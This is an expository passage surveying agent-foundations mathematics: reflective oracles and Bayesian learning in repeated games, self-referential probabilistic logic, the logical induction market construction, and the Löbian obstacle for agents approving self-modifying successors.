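The agents in the previous section knew each other's programs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) asked what happens when players must learn how the others behave. Their players repeat the same game forever and see each other's moves. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected discounted payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium if every prior contains a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

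The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Small classes with this property are easy to find. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, let g_t be the strategy that cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, its best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon and then defect for good, and this strategy is also one of the g_t. If we add tit for tat to the class, the best response may no longer belong to it.

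*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why we can't simply add the missing strategies. Adding player 1's best response changes what player 2 should believe, and therefore player 2's best response, which may now be missing from the class. Adding player 2's new best response then changes what player 1 should believe, and so on. A solution has to be a fixed point of this process. The class of all computable strategies is not a fixed point, because the best response to a mixture of all of them is not computable.

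Wyeth and colleagues fix a reflective oracle O and consider all strategies that a machine with access to O can carry out. Each machine takes the history of the game so far and outputs the next action. If the machine might not halt, the oracle's numbers q supply the missing probabilities. Every machine therefore defines a strategy, so one can list the whole class. Without the oracle, listing the machines that always return an action would require solving the halting problem.

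Best responses stay inside the class for three reasons:

- *The prior is in the class.* A machine with access to O can find the action probabilities of any listed strategy by binary search, and can therefore mix the strategies with chosen weights. Some natural weights, such as those that favour short programs, are computable only from below and don't add up to 1. For these, Wyeth and colleagues use the recursion theorem to write a machine that asks the oracle about its own completed probabilities and uses the replies to normalise the mixture.
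- *The value of an action is computable with O.* The player computes its expected payoff over a finite number of rounds. Discounting limits how much all later rounds can add, so a longer calculation gives any desired accuracy.
- *One call chooses the better action.* Accurate estimates can't settle an exact tie. The player therefore uses the single oracle call from the previous section.

For any strategy in the class, the mixture assigns every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy assigns it. This is enough for the mixture's predictions to converge to those of the true strategy. It also limits how much the player loses while learning. If the prior gives an opponent's strategy weight 1/1000, the player's total logarithmic score is never more than log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, worse than that of someone who knew the strategy.

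Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose heads and tails about equally often. The players in this construction get their randomness from the oracle's outputs at ties. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but that response may lie outside the class.

John Nachbar (1997, 2005) had proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once. Roughly, the conditions are that players learn to predict each other, that simple changes such as renaming the actions don't lead out of the class, that players always have nearly best responses in the class, and that every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart there that takes only actions to which the random one gives substantial probability. A diagonal argument shows that Wyeth and colleagues'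 class fails the last condition. The class contains a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle what the t-th machine would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is the t-th machine for some t, so in round t it takes an action that the diagonal strategy never takes.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) raise an objection that is harder to dismiss. They add a small random real number to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players stop randomising and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that payoffs in their model must be computable, which excludes arbitrary real numbers, and that, for machines that don't halt, the oracle can adjust the probabilities until two actions have exactly equal value. This answers the objection within that model, but only countably many real numbers are computable, so the restriction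 excludes almost all the payoffs Foster and Young had in mind.

### Learning a game without knowing the rules

Bayesian players who don't know what game they are playing can fail to reach an equilibrium, even when their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in repeated Matching Pennies. Player 1, who wins when the choices match, repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 therefore wins two thirds of the time. Player 2 could win every round by playing the opposite of player 1's move, but believes that any departure from heads would very probably lead to zero reward forever. Player 1 has a similar belief about departing from its own pattern. Neither player tests its belief, so neither learns that it is false.

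Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts as if that hypothesis were certain. It follows the resulting policy until the rewards still to come are only a small share of those that remained when it drew the hypothesis, then draws again. This share shrinks towards zero over time, so the player follows each policy long enough to learn from it. In the example, player 2 would eventually draw a hypothesis under which playing tails is safe.

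The hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with access to O can simulate. Each environment covers both the game and the other players, so a player need not know at the start that other players exist. A Thompson sampler is also such a machine, so the hypotheses include environments that contain other Thompson samplers. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all players in any computable game use Thompson sampling over these hypotheses, then for every ε > 0 the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The game need not consist of repeated rounds.

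This is weaker than what players can achieve if they know the game and each other's programs. In that case, the recursion theorem and the oracle give strategies that are best responses after every possible history. Thompson samplers learn only about histories that occur, so their strategies may be poor after histories that don't occur.

Convergence to best responses is also a weaker standard of success than it sounds. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that random exploration may permanently disable an agent, after which every policy counts as optimal because the agent's actions no longer matter. The players in these theorems could therefore meet the standard by disabling themselves through exploration.

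The most demanding assumption is that all players use the same reflective oracle O. A player with a different one may follow a strategy that no machine with access to O can carry out. The other players' priors then give that strategy no weight, and the proof that they learn to predict it no longer applies. The theorems also require finitely many actions and observations, bounded rewards and a computable discount rate. Thompson sampling needs prior weights that are computable and add up to 1, because otherwise sampling might never produce a hypothesis.

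If O is limit-computable, so are the players' strategies, and Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that practical approximations are possible. But a real player has to move eventually, and it can't tell whether its current approximation to the oracle will still change.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also use its oracle to predict itself. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns a model of its own behaviour and picks the action that would be best now if it later acted as that model predicts, rather than planning its whole future. Their analysis assumes that the agent's policy belongs to the class of policies its self-model covers, but they gave no class for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues show that it holds for the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle. It is natural to assume a shared oracle here, since the agent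 is predicting itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which a group at Google published in November 2025, drops the separation between the agent and its environment. Its agents assign probabilities to whole *universes*, programs that produce both the agent's actions and its observations, so an action can be evidence about the environment. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, against a program it believes will make the same choice with probability r. It expects 2r points given that it cooperates and 3 − 2r given that it defects, so it cooperates if r is above 3/4, whereas the oracle agents of the previous section defect even against exact copies.

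Such beliefs arise naturally from a prior that favours short programs. If an agent and its opponent share much of their code, a universe containing both has a shorter description than the two separate descriptions combined. The paper proves that, under every prior of this type, some agents and environments are related to an arbitrarily high degree.

The paper offers two constructions to ensure that universes containing these agents are among the agents' own hypotheses. The first extends Wyeth and colleagues' use of reflective oracles to whole universes. The second replaces the oracle with a *reflective universal inductor*. This is a weighted mixture of programs that may query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions, so the fixed point is now the predictor itself.

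| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query is about | The output of any machine | The next bit that the mixture predicts |
| Programs that never halt | The oracle may assign them any output | They add nothing to the prediction |
| Calls before each output bit | Unlimited | A number the program fixes before its first call |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents have the same one |
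| Planning | Unlimited horizon | Approximate, a finite number of steps ahead |

The inductor is closer to ordinary Bayesian prediction because it doesn't assign outputs to programs that have none. The drawback is the limit on calls, which rules out exact planning. The paper proves that an inductor exists for every prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, but leaves open whether each prior has only one.

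With either construction, groups of these agents converge to what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent acts almost optimally given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Agents that use the inductor must look further ahead and calculate more accurately over time. An agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead may never reach a best response, even relative to its own beliefs. The paper's counterexample also applies to Self-AIXI and refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that all reasonable hypothesis classes avoid the problem.

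This kind of equilibrium is a weak requirement. For any deterministic policy, the paper constructs beliefs under which that policy is the agent's best response, much like the beliefs of the players stuck in Matching Pennies. Self-prediction can make the problem worse, because the agent may take a departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. The authors suggest Thompson sampling as a remedy but have not yet adapted it to agents whose beliefs about their own actions and about the world depend on each other.

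## Giving probabilities to sentences about those same probabilities

Reflective oracles give probabilities for the outputs of machines. An agent that reasons about mathematics also needs probabilities for sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. By Tarski's theorem, no consistent theory extending PA has a truth predicate for its own language, which seems to be an obstacle to assigning probabilities to such sentences.

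*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* describes two older responses. One builds a tower of languages, each defining truth for the one below it. The other, which Kripke's construction follows, leaves some sentences neither true nor false. But many sentences that aren't paradoxical also end up undefined, and that value gives little information about a sentence, while a probability can give more.

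### A probability function that describes itself

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a theory can contain a symbol for its own probabilities that is accurate to within any positive error. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which announced their paper, calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

We start with a consistent theory T, such as PA or a set theory, and add a symbol Pr for a function from codes of sentences to numbers between 0 and 1. T puts no other constraints on Pr. Outside the theory, let P be a function that gives a probability to every sentence of the enlarged language. P is *coherent* if it obeys the usual laws: contradictions have probability 0, tautologies have probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ) for all φ and ψ. We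 also require P to give every theorem of T probability 1.

A coherent P corresponds to a way of choosing a complete theory at random. The procedure goes through all the sentences in order. It adds each sentence φ with the probability that P gives φ conditional on the sentences already added, and otherwise adds the negation of φ. The chance that φ ends up in the theory is P(φ).

We want the symbol Pr to describe the function P. The most natural requirement is that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

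a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent P satisfies this requirement. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that T proves equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. Under the requirement, P(G) is less than 1 exactly when P assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. But a coherent P gives equivalent sentences the same probability, so P(G) would be less than 1 exactly when it equals 1.

Christiano and his coauthors keep only one direction, which they call the *reflection principle*:

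if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Suppose P(φ) = 0.3. Then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜φ⌝) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, to the statement that it lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on. P need not assign probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜φ⌝) is exactly 0.3.

This is enough to give the liar sentence a consistent probability. Let G now be equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.3. If P(G) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.3, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. Hence P(G) = 0.3. For every ε > 0, P then assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) being within ε of 0.3, but it assigns probability 0.3 to Pr(⌜G⌝) being below 0.3 and probability 0.7 to its being at least 0.3. The same argument gives P(G) = p for any threshold p above 0 and up to 1.

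### Where Kakutani's theorem comes in

Showing that P(G) must be 0.3 doesn't show that any P satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences at once. The paper proves that such a P exists using the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

Let A be the set of coherent functions that give the theorems of T probability 1. For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of all P′ in A that describe P correctly, meaning that P′ gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b" whenever a < P(φ) < b. A fixed point is a P that belongs to f(P), so that it describes itself correctly. The hypotheses hold for the following reasons:

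- *A is nonempty, compact and convex.* It contains at least one function because T is consistent. The laws of coherence are equations that survive limits and averages, so A is a closed convex subset of the lists of numbers in [0, 1].
- *Each f(P) is nonempty and convex.* T leaves the values of Pr open, so adding a correct description of P can't make T inconsistent. If two functions are both certain of a sentence, so is any average of them.
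- *f has a closed graph.* Suppose Pₙ tends to P, P′ₙ tends to P′, and each P′ₙ describes Pₙ correctly. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b from some n onward. From there on P′ₙ gives "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b" probability 1, and so does the limit P′.

The graph is closed only because the principle uses strict inequalities. With ≤ instead, P(φ) could equal b while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly larger. The limit P′ would then have to assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, even though none of the functions P′ₙ had to.

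### What the reflective function costs

P is uncomputable, as Kumar notes, but self-reference is not the cause. Suppose a program could compute some coherent P to any accuracy, where P gives the axioms of PA probability 1. The program could then go through the sentences one by one, wait until the approximations show that either the sentence or its negation has positive probability given the earlier choices, and add that one to the theory. The result would be a complete, consistent and computable theory containing PA, which Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, look for weaker conditions on the probabilities of arithmetical sentences. Their most natural candidate allows probabilities that a formula of arithmetic can define, but none that a program can compute.

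P also can't assign probability 1 to the reflection principle it obeys. Let G be the liar sentence with threshold 1, which is equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. P assigns probability 1 to G, so it also assigns probability 1 to the statement that G has probability less than 1. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses a sentence of this kind to show that the rule "if φ has probability 1, then so does the statement that φ has probability 1" contradicts even a minimal set of axioms for probability.

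*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a stronger result. Let R be the sentence "Pr is coherent and obeys the reflection principle." If P obeys the principle, it must give R probability 0. The proof uses G, the liar sentence with threshold 1, which is equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. Assume R, and suppose Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. By the reflection principle in R, Pr gives probability 1 to the sentence "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1". That sentence is equivalent to G, so by coherence Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1, a contradiction. So R implies Pr(⌜G⌝) = 1, which means that G is false. Since P(G) = 1, P(R) must be 0.

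The post came out of an attempt to build a system that gave its own reflection principle a small positive probability. The system could then have conditioned on the principle repeatedly, each time gaining more power to reason about itself. It cannot do this if the principle has probability 0. The post adds that some coherent P does give probability 1 to its own coherence and to the principle, but such a P does not obey the principle. Allowing a fixed error in the version that P asserts might help. In the comments, Christiano suspects that a suitable liar sentence rules out this approach too, but says that someone should check the details.

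P also assigns probability 0 to a general claim whose every instance has probability 1. For the same G, P assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) > 1/2, Pr(⌜G⌝) > 2/3, Pr(⌜G⌝) > 3/4, and so on, and to any finite conjunction of these sentences. But their infinite conjunction implies that Pr(⌜G⌝) is at least 1, which makes G false, so P assigns the infinite conjunction probability 0.

Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that the probability of "every number has property X" should be the limit of the probabilities that 0 has it, that 0 and 1 both have it, and so on. The example shows that no P satisfying the reflection principle can meet this condition. Even without self-reference, the condition forces any coherent function that gives probability 1 to the axioms of PA to give probability 1 to every true arithmetical sentence and 0 to every false one. A formula defining such a function would also define arithmetical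 truth, and Mercier and colleagues use Tarski's theorem to show that no such formula exists.

The 2013 paper concludes that Tarski's obstacle arises, in a sense, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision. This is a fair description for individual sentences, since allowing an infinitesimal error removes the contradiction from each liar sentence. But P still can't assign probability 1 to the general principle that makes it accurate.

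### Beliefs as prices that change

A coherent P is of no use to someone who is still working out a calculation. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is 7". If φ is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) do not require the reasoner to be coherent at any particular time. They require instead that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner's changing probabilities.

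The reasoner publishes a list of prices each day. The price Pₙ(φ) is its probability for the sentence φ on day n, and a share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A slow theorem prover also publishes a growing list of theorems, which by day n might include every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters.

Each day, a *trader* orders shares in finitely many sentences. The number of shares it orders in each sentence, negative for a sale, is given by a formula in the prices up to and including that day's. The formulas may use fractions, addition, multiplication, maxima and a safe form of division, so they are continuous. A trader is *efficient* if a program can write down its formulas for day n in time polynomial in n. For example, a trader can compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, without using the meaning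 of φ.

We value a trader's holdings on day n in every *plausible world*, an assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above, so that it makes unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount.

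Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day t, all the shares are then worth $1, and each new purchase earns another 50 cents. The trader never has more than 50t cents at risk, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never proves or disproves. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof.

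A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of price lists that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and his coauthors give an algorithm and prove that it computes a logical inductor for every theorem prover of this kind.

### A market maker for one trader

The algorithm's main component, MarketMaker, receives a trader's formulas for the day and chooses prices at which the trader can make almost no profit. This is difficult because the trader's orders and the prices depend on each other.

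Consider a single sentence at price p. If the trader buys s shares, it gains s(1 − p) if the sentence is true and loses sp if it is false. The *price-adjustment map* adds the number of shares to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, p + s)).

The map adds shares to dollars, which makes no economic sense, but the trader can't profit at its fixed points. If the map leaves a sentence's price unchanged, the trader is either not trading that sentence, buying at $1, or selling at $0, because any other purchase would raise the price and any other sale would lower it. A share is worth between $0 and $1, so none of these can make a profit in any world, whether or not that world is consistent with the theorems.

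With k sentences, the map adjusts all k prices at once and takes a k-dimensional cube to itself. It is continuous because the trader's formulas are, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point. The same three possibilities apply to each sentence separately, and adding up the results shows that the whole order makes no profit in any world.

The table shows how the map responds to three ways of trading one sentence.

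| Shares ordered at price p | Adjusted price | Fixed point | Trader's profit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 − p | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0, since it orders nothing |
| 1 at every price | 1 | 1 | 0 if the sentence is true, −1 if false |
| 1 if p < 1/2, otherwise −1 | 1 if p < 1/2, otherwise 0 | none | no fixed point |

The trader ordering 0.6 − p shares buys below 0.6 and sells above it, as if it assigned the sentence a probability of 60%, so the market maker sets the price at 0.6. The trader that always buys pushes the price up to 1, where its purchase can't make a profit.

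No price is safe against the trader that switches at 1/2. When the price is below 1/2, the trader buys a share and gains more than 50 cents if the sentence is true. When the price is 1/2 or above, it sells a share and gains at least 50 cents if the sentence is false.

### Why traders must be continuous

The switching trader might still lose money on an ordinary sentence, because the world where it profits may not be the real one. But suppose χ is the sentence "today's market price of χ is below 1/2". If the price is below 1/2, the trader buys and χ is true. If the price is 1/2 or more, the trader sells and χ is false. Either way, the trader makes at least 50 cents. Given a new sentence of this kind every day, such a trader could exploit any market by waiting for the prover to settle each bet before placing the next. Logical inductors therefore would not exist if the definition allowed traders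 to switch abruptly like this.

Garrabrant and his coauthors therefore allow only continuous orders. A similar trader that is permitted buys one share below 0.49, sells one above 0.51, and changes its order steadily in between. Its order is 0 at exactly 1/2, so that price is safe against it. A narrower transition would be closer to the jump but would still contain a safe price. Requiring continuity amounts to letting traders see prices only to finite precision.

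Reflective oracles overcome the same obstacle by randomising at exact ties, which requires Kakutani's theorem. Similarly, the switching trader could be allowed to order any number of shares from −1 to 1 when the price is exactly 1/2. A fixed point would then exist, but prices near it would be useless, because at 0.499 the trader would still buy a full share and could gain 50.1 cents. With continuous traders, prices close to a fixed point are almost as good as the fixed point, which makes the market computable.

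MarketMaker tries lists of rational prices one at a time and stops at the first where the trader's profit on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world. Only the truth values of the k sentences in the trader's order matter, so each list requires checking at most 2ᵏ cases. The search must end because the largest profit over these cases is a continuous function of the prices and is at most 0 at the fixed point, so it is at most 2⁻ⁿ at some rational prices nearby.

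For the trader that orders 0.6 − p shares, suppose the search tries fractions in order of their denominators. On day 3 the trader may gain at most 1/8, or 12.5 cents. A price of 0 would let it gain 60 cents and a price of 1 would let it gain 40, so both fail. At 1/2 it buys a tenth of a share and gains at most 5 cents, so the market maker accepts 1/2. On day 5 the limit is 1/32, or about 3.1 cents, so 1/2 fails and the search continues through thirds and quarters until it reaches 3/5.

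A trader facing this market maker every day gains at most $1 in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), so it can't exploit the market. The impossibility of computing exact Brouwer fixed points doesn't matter, because the algorithm only needs prices at which the trader can't gain much, and these don't have to be close to a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist and that the search for them will halt.

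### Combining all efficient traders

Given one trader's formulas, MarketMaker sets prices that the trader cannot exploit. A logical inductor needs prices that no efficient trader can exploit, so the algorithm combines all efficient traders into one, called TradingFirm, and uses MarketMaker to set prices that TradingFirm cannot exploit.

1. *List the traders.* Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, run the program for the number of steps the polynomial allows. If it has produced a valid order by then, use the order, and otherwise order nothing. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list. Trader k joins the firm on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.
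2. *Give each trader a budget.* For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that can never be more than $b down in any plausible world. If an order could take the copy below that limit, scale the whole order down until it can't. Suppose a copy with a budget of $3 is already $2 down in some world, and its next order could lose another $4 there. The copy places only a quarter of the order.
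3. *Add the copies together.* Give the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2^−(k+b). The sum over all budgets is infinite, but a budget larger than anything the trader could have lost so far has no effect, so the program can compute the sum.

Without the budgets, a reckless trader's unlimited losses could cancel a clever trader's unlimited gains. The budgets limit the firm's total loss to the sum of b · 2^−(k+b) over all k and b, which is $2.

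If an efficient trader exploited the market, its losses would be limited, so some budget b would never restrict it. The firm's copy of the trader with that budget would make unlimited gains, even after they were multiplied by its fixed positive weight. Since the rest of the firm can lose no more than $2, the firm would exploit the market too. But MarketMaker sets prices so that the firm never gains more than $1. So no efficient trader exploits the market, and the prices form a logical inductor. The firm is not an efficient trader, but it only has to be computable for MarketMaker to work.

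Many properties follow from the absence of exploitation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving below 0.4 and above 0.5, a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent. Prices can also reflect patterns long before the prover confirms them. If an efficient program writes down a theorem φₙ for each n, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1 even if the proofs become enormously long. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these theorems cheaply and wait for the proofs.

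### Prices for sentences about prices

The market is a program, so PA can express statements about its prices, and traders can bet on them. For example, let φₙ be an efficiently generated sequence of sentences, and consider the claim that the price of φₙ on day n lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The market learns to price such claims correctly. On day n, the claim's price is close to 1 if the price of φₙ is inside the interval by at least a small margin δₙ, and close to 0 if it is outside by at least δₙ. Both δₙ and the error in the claim's price shrink to 0 as n grows.

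This resembles the 2013 reflection principle, but the symbol for the market's prices refers to an actual computation, so PA can prove the exact value of each price once the program has run. While the market is setting today's prices, its estimates of them are only approximate.

For each n, let χₙ be the paradoxical sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8", which exists by the diagonal lemma. The price of χₙ on day n converges to 0.8 as n grows. If the price were often below 0.79, a trader could buy χₙ on those days, and every share would turn out to be worth $1. If it were often above 0.81, a trader could sell shares that would turn out to be worthless.

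Each χₙ is still either true or false. It is true if its price on day n is 0.7999 and false if that price is 0.8001. After day n, anyone can run the market program to find out which, and the price of χₙ then moves to 1 or 0. On day n itself, the answer depends on digits too fine for efficient traders to act on, and they can't find a bias to bet on either. As n grows, the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%.

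The reflective function P also gives its liar sentence a probability exactly equal to the threshold, but nothing ever settles which side of the threshold the symbol's value is on. A logical inductor does settle this, after a delay of a day or more.

### Limits of logical inductors

Some of the difficulty with infinite conjunctions remains. The market becomes confident that no PA proof of length up to n contains a contradiction, even if we replace n with any computable function of n, however fast it grows. But the price of "PA is consistent" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of a sentence that PA can't refute fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, and so on, spending no more than $1 on an unlimited number of shares that would all pay out in some plausible world. Gaifman's condition would require the price of consistency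 to approach 1, but Garrabrant and his coauthors note that no computable method can satisfy that condition and also have coherent beliefs in the limit.

The prices of any logical inductor converge, but no program can calculate how long this takes. Suppose a program could give, for every provable φ and every error, a day after which the price of φ stays within that error of 1. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is still too low after one of those days. If φ has a proof, the search finds it. If not, the price converges to something below 1, and the check eventually finds it too low. No program can decide provability in PA, so the rate of convergence is not computable.

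The running time depends more on the algorithm. Garrabrant and his coauthors call it "abysmal" but don't give a figure, since the time depends on the order in which the program lists traders and fractions. Even a search in steps of one cent over 20 sentences has about 10⁴⁰ price lists to try, each with up to a million combinations of truth values to check. Restricting the market to traders that run in, say, quadratic time would make it faster, but it would learn less.

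A cleverer search would not make market making easy in general either. Let g be any continuous map from the cube of prices to itself, and consider a trader that orders g(p) − p shares at prices p. The price-adjustment map is then g. If the trader can gain at most ε in any world at prices p, then g moves each of those prices by at most √ε. So a fast method for finding safe prices against every such trader would also find approximate Brouwer fixed points quickly. That problem is PPAD-complete and underlies the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria. A logical inductor constructed in some other way might avoid it.

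Finally, bets can depend on the market's own prices only through *soft thresholds*. A bet that depends on whether a price is above 0.5 must use a quantity that rises continuously, for example from 0 at 0.5 to 1 at 0.51. Brouwer's theorem requires this continuity, but no other theorem would make the market's prices accurate for all sharp statements about its current prices. If χ says "today's price of χ is below 0.5", an accurate price for χ would have to be near 1 if it was below 0.5 and near 0 otherwise, so no price is accurate. The same restriction applies to the theorem that a logical inductor trusts its own later prices.

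## Trusting a successor that reasons as you do

An agent that acts only on proofs may want to hand its work over to a successor, such as a faster version of itself. The agent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because it builds the successor to find actions that it would not have found itself. So it has to approve the successor based on how the successor reasons. If the successor searches for proofs in the same system and acts by the same rule, approving it seems easy.

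Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed in 2013 that it isn't straightforward for an agent to trust a successor that reasons as it does. They called an agent *tiling* if it approves building highly similar agents, which can then do the same, so that the pattern repeats. Barasz and Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, according to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft.

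### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be a theory that extends PA and can describe the agent's world, and let G be the agent's goal. The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action leads to G. It is now considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. Write φ(b) for "if the successor takes action b, then G". The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will take some action b.
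2. It acts only on proofs in T, so □φ(b).
3. Therefore φ(b).
4. The successor takes b, so G.

The agent can get lines 1 and 2 by studying the successor's source code. Line 3 needs □φ(b) → φ(b), and since the agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, T must prove this for every b. By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ(b) for every b. The successor would find those proofs too, and would take whichever action it examined first. If that action failed to achieve G, T would have proved something false. This problem, called the *Löbian obstacle*, means the agent can't get line 3 from a sound T unless the first action the successor examines happens to achieve G.

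The agent can still approve a successor whose behaviour it can work out in detail. But it can't approve one on the general ground that T's theorems are true, which is the reason we would approve the agent itself.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a more cautious agent with the same difficulty. The agent has a default action for every situation. A component that it doesn't fully trust suggests alternatives, each with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least that of the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the check fails. Anyone who believes that T is sound can see that this agent never does worse than its default. But if T could prove the same about a successor of this design by appealing to its own soundness, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every action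 open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default. The default would then be the worst possible policy. The design resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The obstacle also affects agents that don't use formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the three conditions behind Löb's theorem. Adding self-referring sentences to such a logic makes it inconsistent. Logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence. Logics of belief assume only that an agent never believes a contradiction. This is the same assumption applied just to the sentence "0 = 1", and it is enough to derive 0 = 1. The paper proposes two logics that avoid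 the problem.

### Successors that use weaker theories

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that uses T₇. It can make the four-line argument for a successor that uses T₆, that successor can make it for one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the current agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

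Starting with a higher n allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number. An agent that used all the theories Tₙ combined could pick any n for its successor, but that choice would limit the number of rewrites after it. Every successor also accepts fewer proofs than the agent that built it, although the purpose of self-improvement is to produce successors that can do more.

### The button that nobody presses

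Suppose an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. If it fully trusts its own later reasoning, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have a valid argument that the button will get pressed after that. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that it can wait. The agent repeats this argument at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*, which Yudkowsky had described in a 2013 note.

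Let v be 1 if waiting leads to a pressed button and 0 if it doesn't. When every agent waits, waiting now has the same value as waiting at the next step. This gives the "copy" equation v = v, which both 1 and 0 satisfy. The trusting agent proves v = 1 and therefore waits, as does every successor, so the button is never pressed and v = 0.

An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that it should trust its later self, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox, and that a good remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The probability function that Christiano and his coauthors constructed in 2013 replaces proofs with probabilities, but it leads to the paradox in almost the same form.

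### Trusting the successor for one step less

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found constructions in which agents can approve successors forever without their theories becoming weaker than some chosen level. Their parametric approach adds to PA a constant κ, which stands for a natural number but doesn't specify which. The resulting theory Tκ has the axioms

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

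In a simple version, the goal is to avoid accidents. An agent takes an action if Tκ proves "if I do this, there will be no accident in the next κ steps". Suppose it considers handing over, in one harmless step, to a successor that uses the same theory and rule and is sure to find some action that passes. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ > 0, the successor will act only if Tκ proves that its action leads to no accident for κ steps, and by the axiom there will then be none for κ − 1 steps. Adding the handover step gives κ steps without an accident, so the handover passes the agent's test. The successor can later use the same argument.

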